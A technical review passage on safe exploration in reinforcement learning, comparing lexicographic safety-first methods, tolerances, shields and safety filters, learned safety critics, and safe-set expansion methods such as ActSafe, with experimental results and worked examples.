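The robot has to break vases to meet the fourth condition. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms are meant to produce a safe final policy and do not guarantee safety during learning. The last condition is hard to check because nobody knows the true values in advance. Read literally, it also excludes exact ties, so reward would never affect which action the robot chooses. The team presumably means the smallest difference above zero.

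The policy-gradient algorithm improves safety as far as it can, then improves reward while keeping safety within a small tolerance of the level it reached. Lagrange multipliers enforce this limit, which is based on the agent's own best safety level rather than a budget the designer chose. The algorithm can train on both objectives at once if the reward updates are slow enough for safety to settle first. It has the same guarantees as the ordinary method it builds on, which may ensure only a policy that no small change would improve.

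The team compared one value-based and two policy-gradient agents with three cost-constrained methods. They ran each method ten times in each of three environments.

- **CartSafe.** The agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost for leaving a safe region. The constrained methods had a cost limit of 10. All the lexical agents and two of the constrained methods learned fairly safe policies. The value-based agent earned the most reward of these, about as much as agents with no safety objective. The policy-gradient agents reduced cost further but earned less.
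- **GridNav.** The agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and 10% of its moves go in a random direction. The value-based agent was the safest of all but earned no reward. The policy-gradient agents were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most.
- **Intersection.** A car earns 10 for getting through heavy traffic and incurs a cost of 1 per collision. Every method had about as many collisions as a driver acting at random, although their rewards still improved.

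The zero reward in GridNav may have the same cause as the robot's failure to leave its starting place. Random moves make any trip near an unsafe square slightly risky, so an agent that stays away scores better on safety. The experiments did not test this explanation.

Skalse and colleagues describe the result in Intersection as failing gracefully, because the agents improved on the second objective when the first was too difficult. This is a serious weakness for safety, because the cars got better at reaching their destinations while crashing as often as a random driver.

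### Ties and tolerances

Learned safety estimates are almost never exactly equal. Suppose two routes are equally harmless, but the robot's cost critic predicts 0.0001 broken vases on one and 0.0003 on the other. Under a strict ranking, the robot always takes the first route, even if the second yields ten times the reward. Without a tolerance for small differences, random errors in the safety estimates determine almost every choice, so the exploration bonus has almost no effect.

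*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) illustrates the effect of a tolerance with three actions:

| Action | Safety value | Reward value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Under a strict ranking, the agent chooses action a. With a tolerance of 0.3, action c also counts as safe, and the agent chooses it because its reward is 5 higher. With a tolerance above 1, the agent chooses action b.

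Harm within the tolerance does not affect the agent's choice. The agent would still choose c if its reward were only 10.01, whereas a weighted sum with λ = 1 would reject it, because an extra 0.01 of reward does not make up for 0.2 of harm. A tolerance therefore limits how much harm a bonus can lead the agent to accept, but the agent will accept harm up to that limit for even a tiny gain in reward.

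The harm can also build up over time, because the agent applies the tolerance at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total can exceed the minimum by at most

τ / (1 − γ)

and give an example that reaches this limit. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1, or one whole vase. Reducing it to 0.01 would require τ = 0.0001, which is smaller than the difference between the two noisy estimates above. Finer control makes this worse. If the robot acts twice as often, and the designer raises γ to 0.995 so that it plans over the same period, the limit doubles to 2.

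A designer can instead set a fixed threshold. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual formula, which replaces each value with

min(threshold, value)

so that all values above the threshold tie. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches using travel times. A threshold might require arriving within 30 minutes, while a tolerance might allow a trip 20% slower than the fastest possible.

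Tercan and Prabhu find that Q-learning, a standard value-based method, performs very poorly with thresholds in most cases. One known reason is that it can't account for rewards the agent has already received, so a robot that has used up its allowance of harm would start the next step with a full one. They also report that an earlier algorithm is guaranteed to succeed only with tolerances that are generally too small to be useful.

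Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off between objectives that a looser limit allows. Their agent had to balance a pole on a cart. Its more important objectives were to keep the pole within a narrow range of angles and the cart within a narrow range of positions, and its less important objective was to use as little force as possible. They trained a separate network for each objective, then combined the networks by lexical priority.

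With a limit of 5% on the time outside each range, the cart and pole were outside for less than 1% of the time, and the lexical agent used an average force of 1.39 newtons. With a limit of 15%, the agent used most of the extra allowance, spending 12.2% of the time outside one range and 8.5% outside the other, which reduced the force by 16% to 1.17 newtons. An agent trained on a weighted sum that the team tuned for the 5% limit was almost as safe as the lexical agent under that limit but used 2.54 newtons. The team acknowledges that better tuning might have closed that gap. But the weighted agent would have needed retraining for a different limit, while the lexical agent used the same networks for both.

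### When the safety estimate is wrong

An agent that strictly ranks safety first follows its safety estimates even when they are wrong. Suppose a familiar hallway has a true cost of 0.02 and an unfamiliar room has a true cost of 0.2. The critic predicts 0.03 for the hallway and, because it has little data, 0.01 for the room. The hallway also earns 0.1 more reward. An agent using a weighted sum with λ = 1 takes the hallway, which has a net advantage of 0.08. A lexical agent takes the room because its predicted cost is slightly lower, though its true cost is ten times higher.

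The critic's mistakes can last much longer when it wrongly predicts harm than when it wrongly predicts safety. If it predicts harm in a safe hallway, the robot will not go and check, however large the exploration bonus. Only a random action, or a change in the critic's predictions for similar places, would correct the mistake. Ranking safety above exploration restricts the exploration that would show the agent what is safe, which is why some methods start from a policy known to be safe and expand from there.

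Giuseppi and Pietrabissa warn that biased value estimates can break their method's guarantee, and they used a version of Q-learning designed to reduce the bias. The underestimates of cost that Gao and colleagues measured would be a particular problem for a lexical agent, because it has no penalty weight that a designer could raise to compensate. Halving every cost estimate would double the true harm that a tolerance allows, though it would not change a strict ranking.

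### LexiSafe

An agent can avoid causing harm during training by learning from recorded data without acting. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy this way, alternating between a phase that reduces cost and a phase that increases reward. Both phases keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, where the estimates are more reliable.

The reward phase also uses a cost budget and a Lagrange multiplier. Any policy within the budget counts as safe enough, so LexiSafe solves a constrained problem with an added safety phase rather than applying a strict ranking.

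The results show the difference. The team compared LexiSafe with five other methods on 12 simulated robot tasks, with costs scaled so that 1 is the budget:

| Method | Reward / cost, five Safety Gymnasium tasks | Reward / cost, seven Bullet Safety Gym tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 / 0.15 | 0.54 / 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 / 0.14 | 0.40 / 0.01 |

All three methods stayed within the budget on every task. LexiSafe earned the most reward on average, but its cost was more than four times that of LSPC-O on the first group of tasks and about twice as high on the second. Yang and colleagues treat all costs below the budget as equally acceptable. Ranking the methods strictly by average cost would put FISOR first and LexiSafe last.

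The team also tested a version with several ranked costs on driving data, putting crashes above speeding and speeding above reward. It met both cost limits, and still met them when the team reversed the order of the two costs. A weighted sum did not produce a satisfactory policy at any of the crash weights the team tried, from 10 to 5,000. Increasing the weight 500-fold did not reliably reduce crashes, which suggests that the weighted learner failed to find a good policy, rather than that the penalty was too small.

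LexiSafe's guarantee depends on recordings that cover the situations the learned policy will meet. By the paper's formula, halving the permitted error requires four times as much data, and doubling how far ahead the agent plans requires 16 times as much. Since the agent never explores, the method provides no evidence about exploration bonuses.

### Exploring within the permitted actions

No published study appears to have ranked a bonus for novelty, surprise or empowerment below a safety objective and measured harm with and without the bonus. In the closest case, *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) used an entropy reward for varied actions. They trained an agent to avoid an obstacle and then, as a lower-priority task, to reach a goal.

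After the agent learned to avoid the obstacle, the program marked an action as permitted if its safety value was within a chosen tolerance of the best one. For the second task, the value of each action became

ln(c) + value for reaching the goal

where c is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for forbidden ones. Since ln(1) = 0, permitted actions keep their ordinary value. The logarithm of zero counts as minus infinity, so the agent never chooses a forbidden action, however much reward or entropy it offers. Within the permitted set, the agent still prefers better actions but keeps some variety.

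In a simulated world with an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U, the agent had no collisions while learning to reach the goal. Rietz and colleagues compared it with five other approaches, including one that replaced the ban with an extra penalty for forbidden actions. All five had learned to avoid the obstacle almost perfectly, but got worse at it while learning to reach the goal. Some reached the goal faster by driving through the obstacle. The ranked method also kept a simulated robot arm out of a forbidden area.

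The count of zero collisions excludes the earlier stage, when the agent learned about the obstacle with no restrictions on its actions. The designer must also choose the tolerance by hand, on the scale of the learned values, which Rietz and colleagues say may be hard to estimate.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of exploration either, because the team did not run the method without the entropy reward. The training for obstacle avoidance also included that reward, so it could influence which actions the program later permitted. To rank exploration strictly below safety, a designer would have to leave the entropy reward out of the safety values.

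## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield is a component, separate from the learning algorithm, that checks each action before the robot carries it out and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Robotics researchers often call it a safety filter. Rietz and colleagues applied a similar ban within the learning algorithm.

### How to build a shield

The usual method, which Pranger and Könighofer describe in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has five steps:

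1. Write a model of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety. For the robot and the vase, this might be their positions and how often the robot slips.
2. State a safety property, such as "the vase never breaks".
3. Calculate the risk of every action in every state.
4. Choose a threshold, such as 0.01, above which an action counts as unsafe.
5. Choose what replaces a blocked action. It could be braking, the safest action available, or the permitted action that the agent values most.

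The risk of an action is the probability of breaking the vase if the robot takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × lowest achievable risk from s′

The sum is over all possible next states s′. Suppose rolling past the vase has a 5% chance of knocking it over immediately, and otherwise takes the robot into a narrow gap where even the safest behaviour carries a 2% risk. The total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, so a threshold of 0.01 blocks the move. If every available action is above the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

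Some shields give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. Others let it choose freely and then replace unsafe choices. The second kind works with any learning algorithm, but it can distort learning because the agent experiences the result of an action it did not choose.

The shield calculates risk without using reward, so no bonus can unblock an action, and the designer doesn't have to balance β against λ. In *FAITH* (2026), for example, the policy maximises reward alone, and safety affects it only through the filter. The bonus still influences which permitted actions the agent takes.

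### What a shield guarantees

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates two guarantees for a shield with a threshold of zero. An agent that starts in a state where harm is avoidable never causes harm, and the shield never interferes with a policy that was already harmless. As long as the model is accurate, both guarantees hold for every agent, whatever its bonus or level of capability.

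Zero risk is often impossible, or possible only if the robot barely moves. A threshold above zero limits the risk of each action, but the risks add up. If the robot takes 100 permitted actions and each has a 1% chance of breaking the vase, the chance of a breakage is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example where every decision meets a strict threshold but the overall chance of staying safe is as low as you like. An exploration bonus can make this worse by giving the agent a reason to take one permitted risk after another.

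Heck and colleagues measured this problem in a simulated device that serves requests until its battery runs out. They aimed to keep the total risk of reaching a bad state below 1%. An agent trained only on reward had a risk of 47.9%. A common type of shield, which checks each action separately, did not reduce this risk because it allowed everything the agent did. Behind the same shield, an agent trained to prefer safer choices had a risk of 6.3%. The risk therefore still depended on how the agent was trained, so an exploration bonus, which the experiment did not include, could probably erode safety behind such a shield.

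The team also designed a shield that does limit total risk. At first it permits only the safest actions. After each episode, it reviews the choices it blocked and permits those that would keep the worst-case total risk under the limit. In the battery task, this shield reduced the reward-seeking agent's risk to 1.0% while allowing 79% of its choices.

Such a shield sometimes has to block a policy that is safe enough. Suppose a coin flip sends the robot into one of two rooms, each with a vase, and the designer accepts a 50% chance of a breakage. A policy that breaks only the left vase or only the right vase meets this limit, but one that breaks whichever vase it finds does not. The shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the other room, so it can stop the unacceptable policy only by protecting the vase in at least one room, which also blocks an acceptable policy. Heck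 and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environment forces the shield to block an acceptable policy.

### Shields in MiniGrid

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in two MiniGrid worlds, averaging five training runs for each setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for falling into the lava.

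With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

In the second world, an adversary patrolled the grid. The team set the threshold to zero and calculated the risks as if the adversary always made the most dangerous move for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The adversary kept catching the unshielded agent, whose reward stayed low.

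The same penalties applied to all the agents, so the shield prevented harm that the penalties alone did not. None of the agents received a bonus for novelty or surprise.

### A shield that learns its model

Designers often know what could happen in an environment but not how likely it is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates these probabilities while the agent trains. It counts what follows each action, turns the counts into a range of possible probabilities, and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

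Suppose an action's risk is estimated from data at between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper estimate and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and permits it. By default, the team used a robust shield with a 5% limit on risk over the next 100 steps.

They ran each setting 100 times in five small environments. The differences were largest in Crossroads, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of harm, and in Gravity, where it must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into the well.

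| Training | Crossroads: reward / unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward / unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 9.57 / 40.1% | 30.35 / 99.2% |
| Penalty and adaptive shield | 5.12 / 0.0% | 8.27 / 3.9% |

Brorholt and colleagues explain that frequent rewards outweighed a strong penalty in the unshielded agents. In Gravity, an agent with a shield built from the true probabilities received a reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. Having to learn the model therefore reduced the agent's reward by more than half. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe despite the 5% limit. Usually no action in that task met the limit, so the shield had to permit the least risky ones.

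The shield also narrowed exploration. In a world where an ant has to get around a predator, agents with this shield reached the goal along a few narrow paths, while agents with no shield, or with one that used the true probabilities, explored more widely. As with lexical priority, a robust shield can block the exploration that would show a little-known action to be safe, however large the novelty bonus.

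To avoid this deadlock, the agent took a random action on 5% of steps, and the shield did not check these actions. When the team limited the random actions to permitted ones, agents missed better routes in Gravity and in the predator world. In some of the other environments, the change had no significant effect on reward.

Unshielded exploration was therefore sometimes useful, but it left training without a safety guarantee. An episode of 100 steps includes five unchecked actions on average. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that future work direct these actions towards less explored states. That might improve the model faster, but it would also let the agent seek novelty when the shield is off.

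### A novelty bonus in heavy traffic

Chen and Liu (2023), in *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments*, tested a novelty bonus and a safety controller separately and together. The bonus came from random network distillation (RND). A simulated vehicle had to cross an area with 50 moving obstacles, with a reward for reaching the far side and a penalty for a collision.

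The controller calculates a danger index for each obstacle:

φ = (minimum distance)² − (distance)² − k × (rate of change of distance)

With a minimum distance of 2 and k = 1, an obstacle at distance 3 has an index of −5 if the gap is steady and 1 if the gap is closing at 6 per second. When the index is zero or higher, the controller replaces the agent's chosen acceleration with the nearest one that lowers the index fast enough.

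| Training | Reached the goal | Collided | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 2.0% | 31.7% | 66.3% |
| Penalty and RND bonus | 5.2% | 47.8% | 49.5% |
| Penalty and controller | 50.2% | 0.8% | 49.0% |
| Penalty, RND bonus and controller | 71.4% | 1.4% | 27.2% |

Without the controller, adding the bonus raised collisions by 16 percentage points under the same penalty, which is direct evidence of erosion. The figures in that row add up to 102.5%, so one of them is wrong. The average rewards imply a reward of about 2,000 for reaching the goal and a penalty of about 500 for a collision. With those values, the row's average reward fits its collision rate, which suggests that the error is in the last column.

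The reason for the extra collisions is less clear. Agents without the bonus learned to wait at the bottom, where no obstacle could hit them, and the bonus probably drew the other agents into traffic. Chen and Liu do not report the size of the bonus, so we cannot tell whether it outweighed the penalty or the agents drove badly.

With the controller, the bonus raised the success rate by 21 points and the collision rate by only 0.6 points. If the percentages cover all ten training runs of 50 episodes, collisions rose from four to seven, too few to show that the bonus caused the increase. The bonus also cut the training needed to reach a high average reward from 254 episodes to 23. Agents without the controller did not reach that level in 1,000 episodes, with or without the bonus.

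Agents did even better on both safety and success when they learned directly from the controller's corrections, without a novelty bonus. They reached the goal 89.8% of the time and collided 0.8% of the time.

The controller's guarantee covers one moving obstacle, not fifty. In one collision, four obstacles approached from three directions and no acceleration was safe.

### Learned safety critics in unfamiliar states

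When nobody can write a model of the environment, a learned safety critic can estimate the risk. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, used this approach to protect agents that were learning to reach goals spread throughout a space. They first trained a safety policy in simulation. Its critics predicted how many steps the policy would need to return to a stable state, and the policy took control whenever this number was too high.

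In one task, a cart had to reach different positions while balancing a pole. The protected agent reached about 70% of its goals and made at most 27 mistakes in a run of 500,000 steps. An unprotected agent reached about 98% but made far more mistakes. Part of the gap arose because the safety policy kept the cart away from the edge of the track, where some goals lay. With a simulated drone, the protected agent reached almost as many goals as the unprotected one and made at most seven mistakes in a million steps. These counts exclude mistakes made earlier, while the safety policy was being trained.

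On the cart, agents with a threshold of 30 steps made no mistakes in any run but reached few goals. With a threshold of 70, they reached more goals but made many mistakes. The results above come from a compromise in which the safety policy took over at 70 steps and gave back control at 30.

All the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch came too late. Just before a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed widely. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety policy had little training in those states.

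Their agents practised reaching goals and received no novelty bonus. But such a bonus, or one for disagreement between networks, could lead an agent to the places where a learned shield is least reliable. The team suggests using disagreement as a signal to switch to the safety policy sooner, and as an exploration bonus while that policy trains in simulation. The bonus would send the agent to unfamiliar states before mistakes there could do harm.

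Safety critics can also block safe actions. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) describes an earlier method that rejects any action with a safety score below the average for its state. If turning left, turning right and moving forward score 5, 5 and 4, the average is 4.67 and the method rejects moving forward, even when there is no danger nearby. An agent can then get stuck far from the goal. Doan and colleagues instead restrict actions only when the state resembles earlier dangerous ones. They report better exploration in three MiniGrid worlds with lava.

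### Gaps in the model and the safety property

Even with an accurate model, a shield can allow unsafe actions if it doesn't look far enough ahead. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, Brorholt and colleagues' agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road. In Gravity, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

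*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that used an exact simulator to predict the results of a robot's actions. The filter improved safety by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In one combination, the share of safe episodes rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third were still unsafe even though the filter's predictions were exact.

Real models also contain errors. If the designer doesn't know about a loose floorboard, the shield may let the robot roll across it and into the vase. A prediction-error bonus may even draw the robot to the floorboard.

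Shields are also harder to compute when the agent has limited sensors. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, use an 8 × 8 grid in which the agent knows only whether its square is white, red or green. The shield must track every square where the agent might be and permit only actions that are safe from all of them. With 64 squares, there are about 18 quintillion possible sets of squares to consider. Carr and colleagues divide the grid into smaller areas with a shield for each, which lets them protect agents in environments 100 times larger than earlier methods could handle. Their safety guarantee requires a complete list of the possible transitions, but not their probabilities.

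A shield also does not prevent harms that its safety property leaves out. *ShieldNN* (2020) used a filter that almost always stopped a simulated car from hitting obstacles. However, the safety property did not cover curbs, and cars trained with the filter hit the curb more often, both in training and in later tests. Similarly, a shield for the vase would not stop a curious robot from breaking a lamp.

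### Policies that depend on their shield

An agent trained behind a shield may be unsafe without it, like the robot that someone always grabs before it reaches the vase. If the shield steers the robot around the vase and the robot then reaches the dock, training may even reinforce its attempt to steer into the vase. The shield also prevents near-collisions, so the robot never learns how to escape from one.

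Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured this effect in simulated robots that had to cross paths without colliding. They trained teams of three behind a filter, then removed it and also tried the same policies in teams of 16. The table shows how many episodes had a collision:

| Training behind the filter | 3 robots | 16 robots |
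|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from the actions the robots actually carried out | 8.0% | 100% |
| The same, plus copying the filter in artificial near-collisions | 0.0% | 7.0% |

The third method uses the filter to find the right action in artificial dangerous situations, so nothing has to crash. Gadipudi and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of robot motion, that the chance of a collision stays within a limit if the policy copies the filter closely enough. The proof requires the artificial situations to cover those the robots will meet. The robots in the table moved more realistically, so their low collision rates were observed but are not guaranteed. A method that instead penalised unsafe choices during training had collisions in 44% of episodes with three robots.

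The designer can also leave the shield in place after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that the policy's dependence on the shield is then not a problem. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and used behind the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), such a policy learns to avoid needless interventions by the shield. But if the shield fails, the policy may do little to prevent unsafe actions on its own.

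### Stronger agents behind a shield

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applied one learned filter to a weak and a strong robot policy and found that it did not interfere unnecessarily with the strong one. Both policies were trained to imitate demonstrations, so neither had a reward that would have trained it to find gaps in the filter.

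An agent that pursues a reward has a motive to find harmful actions that the shield permits by mistake, if those actions increase its reward. A more capable agent should be better at finding them. It could combine many small risks, cause harm that appears only after the shield's lookahead ends, or exploit a harm that the shield's safety property leaves out. It could also reach more of the unfamiliar states where a learned critic makes errors, and a novelty bonus would further reward it for reaching them.

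Greater skill should help with other failures. A better driver might avoid getting surrounded by obstacles, and a better planner might find a good route using only permitted actions. But an agent that is skilled at the task can still depend on the shield. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests, the standard learner that collided in 98.3% of episodes also reached all its goals.

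## Exploring only with policies judged safe

A shield checks one action at a time. A designer can instead check whole policies and let the agent explore only with those that current evidence shows to be safe. An exploration bonus can then make more policies available to the agent without relaxing the limit on harm.

Suppose the limit on safety cost is 5 and a model predicts a cost of 3 for some policy, plus or minus 4. The true cost could be 7, so the agent may not use the policy. If an uncertainty bonus leads the agent to try similar policies that are already permitted, the margin of error might shrink to 1. The cost would then be at most 4, so the agent could add the policy to its safe set.

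### Being able to return home

Most exploration methods assume that an agent can eventually undo any mistake, but a robot helicopter can't recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore require the agent to keep a way home:

maximise expected reward plus exploration bonus, subject to P(can return home) ≥ δ

Here δ is the minimum probability of return that the designer requires if the agent is recalled at a random moment. The agent needs a reliable return plan, and the existence of a way home doesn't guarantee one. If one of two paths leads home, the other is a trap, and the agent has no idea which is which, it has only a 50% chance of taking the path home.

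Moldovan and Abbeel prove that checking whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to compute.

They tested it in grid worlds where each square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of neighbouring squares. It earned a bonus for moves that would reveal unknown squares. Agents without the return requirement went down cliffs and got stuck, and they explored a smaller share of randomly generated grids than agents with it.

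The stricter condition sometimes made the agent too cautious. In one grid, the agent could return after moving east if an unseen square had any of four of its five possible heights, an 80% chance. The algorithm doubled the estimated chance of failure from 20% to 40%, so the agent would make the move only if δ were below about 60%.

Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. They measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell:

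| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

With no requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A 98% requirement more than doubled what it learned, but a 100% requirement made exploration impossible. When the team ignored uncertainty and planned with the average of the possible maps, a 98% requirement was no better than none. The table gives one figure for each level, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

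A return requirement protects the agent, but whether it protects the vase depends on how the designer defines home. If home is the starting state, with the vase unbroken, a robot that breaks the vase can never return, so the requirement discourages breaking it. It equally discourages harmless changes that the robot can't reverse, such as using up a sheet of paper.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) also requires a safe return but expands the safe set in stages. Before adding a state, its algorithm checks that the state is safe, that the agent can reach it safely, and that the agent can get back safely to the set it already knows.

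### How ActSafe expands the safe set

*ActSafe* uses a limit d on each policy's expected cost instead of a return requirement. Its algorithm works as follows:

1. The designer supplies at least one policy that meets the limit, perhaps from a simulator or from demonstrations.
2. The agent learns a model that predicts what each action will do and gives a margin of error. The model is calibrated if the truth lies within these margins.
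3. The program calculates each policy's cost under the worst model that fits the margins, and permits the policy if this cost is at most d.
4. Among the permitted policies, the agent picks the one expected to pass through the most uncertain situations. This uncertainty is the exploration bonus.
5. The agent runs the policy for one episode and updates the model. The margins shrink, so more policies may meet the limit.
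6. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops pursuing the bonus and maximises the task reward under the same worst-case limit.

For large problems, the team approximates the worst case by

estimated cost = predicted cost + k × uncertainty

where k sets the degree of pessimism. The same uncertainty therefore appears in both the bonus and the cost, but the two don't cancel, because the agent applies the cost limit first. With a limit of 25 and k = 1, a policy with a predicted cost of 10 passes if its total uncertainty is 8 but fails if it is 20. Increasing the weight on the bonus would not change either result.

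### What the theorem guarantees

The idealised version of *ActSafe* comes with a proof that depends on four main assumptions:

- Small changes in the state or action cause only limited changes in what happens and in the cost.
- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The agent starts with at least one safe policy.
- The environment is regular enough for a Gaussian process to be calibrated. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose margins of error are wider further from the data.

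Under these assumptions, every policy the agent runs meets the limit on expected cost with a probability the designer chooses, such as 95%. After enough episodes, the agent also finds a policy whose reward is within ε of the best reward it could reach by expanding the safe set a given number of times.

The proof may require a very large number of episodes. The formula contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling that length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64. An agent may learn much faster in practice.

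The agent may never reach the best safe policy, because the region it considers safe may stop expanding early. As Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) explain in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, the agent can collect data only inside this region and must use that data to predict what happens outside. They prove that the region cannot expand without an assumption that lets the agent make such predictions.

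Suppose the designer knows that starting 1 cm further along can change where the robot ends up by at most 2 cm. A test at the edge of the safe region then predicts, to within 10 cm, where the robot would end up if it started 5 cm beyond that edge. The robot can safely expand the region to that point if the vase is 15 cm from the predicted position, but if the vase is only 5 cm away, the robot has to stay back, even if going further would be harmless.

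A robot in one safe room may also never explore a second if it can't establish that the hallway between them is safe. Yang and colleagues expect exploration to settle in the connected safe region where it began, unless someone restarts the robot elsewhere. In classic control tasks, their method expanded the safe region with no violations, but it assumes an environment without randomness and an initial model that allows for the true outcome of every action.

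### ActSafe in experiments

*ActSafe* first tested its method on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole, using Gaussian processes. The pendulum incurred a cost for spinning too fast and the cart for moving too far from the centre. Each agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan how to swing the pole or pendulum upright.

ActSafe incurred no safety costs while exploring. A version that planned with the model's average prediction instead of its worst case did incur costs, as did OPAX, an explorer that pursues uncertainty without a safety limit. Since all three sought uncertainty, the comparison suggests that worst-case planning prevented these costs. But it also left ActSafe with a lower task reward than either of the other agents.

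In these tests, the program penalized unsafe policies rather than strictly forbidding them. It estimated the worst-case cost from a sample of simulated futures and subtracted a large penalty whenever that estimate exceeded the limit. A fixed penalty can therefore still work alongside an exploration bonus, at least in two small tasks, if the agent applies it to possible harm before acting.

The next experiments used Safety Gym tasks in which the agent learned from camera images, with ten random seeds. A neural network with random initial weights can't produce a useful margin of error, so each agent first collected data with no safety requirement for 200,000 steps (200 full episodes, or 4% of the 5 million training steps). The safety claim doesn't cover any harm during this period.

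After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded the cost limit much less than the methods it was compared with. LAMBDA, an earlier method, earned slightly more reward but had much higher costs.

The team also made three of the tasks harder by giving reward only at or near the goal. ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued only the task reward, and it exceeded the cost limit once across the three tasks. Agents with the bonus could therefore explore effectively while mostly staying within the limit. To measure erosion, the team would also have had to compare how much harm the two agents caused.

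Safety limits sometimes sped up exploration, as they had for the Mars rover. On a cart task with sparse reward, ActSafe learned to swing up the pole after exploring for 1 million steps. OPAX failed after 1 million steps but succeeded after 1.25 million. The team attributes the delay to OPAX spending time on unsafe situations that the task did not require.

### How many extra samples safety needs

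Excluding unsafe policies could also slow learning, because the agent can't test them directly. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) proves a limit on this slowdown. In its setting, the agent explores without any task reward and must then find a nearly optimal policy for any reward the designer chooses.

The agent starts with a safe baseline policy whose expected cost is at least κ below the limit. It uses only this policy until its predictions about the policy are accurate enough. It then repeatedly chooses the most uncertain policy whose predicted cost plus uncertainty stays within the limit.

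Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the permitted error in the final reward. Without a safety limit, the number of exploration episodes needed is at most roughly HS²A/ε². With a limit during exploration, it becomes

(HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

where Δ is the gap between the cost limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. These formulas leave out constants and logarithms. If Δ and κ stay fixed, greater accuracy increases both bounds at about the same rate, which is the sense in which safety needs "nearly no additional" samples.

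The difference can be very large when the limit is strict. Huang and colleagues scale costs so that an episode's total is at most 1. If a broken vase costs 1 and the designer allows one per thousand episodes, the gap Δ can be at most 0.001, so the factor 1/Δ² is at least a million. If the limit is zero, there is no gap and the theorem does not apply.

The gap matters because the proof relies on mixing safe and dangerous policies. Suppose the baseline never breaks the vase, another policy always does, and the limit is an average of one breakage per ten runs. The agent could follow the dangerous policy in 10% of runs and still meet the limit. Huang and colleagues use such mixtures to show that once little uncertainty remains about the permitted policies, little remains about the forbidden ones. Their guarantee of "zero constraint violation" therefore allows some broken vases, and a smaller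 allowance makes it harder to learn about the forbidden policies.

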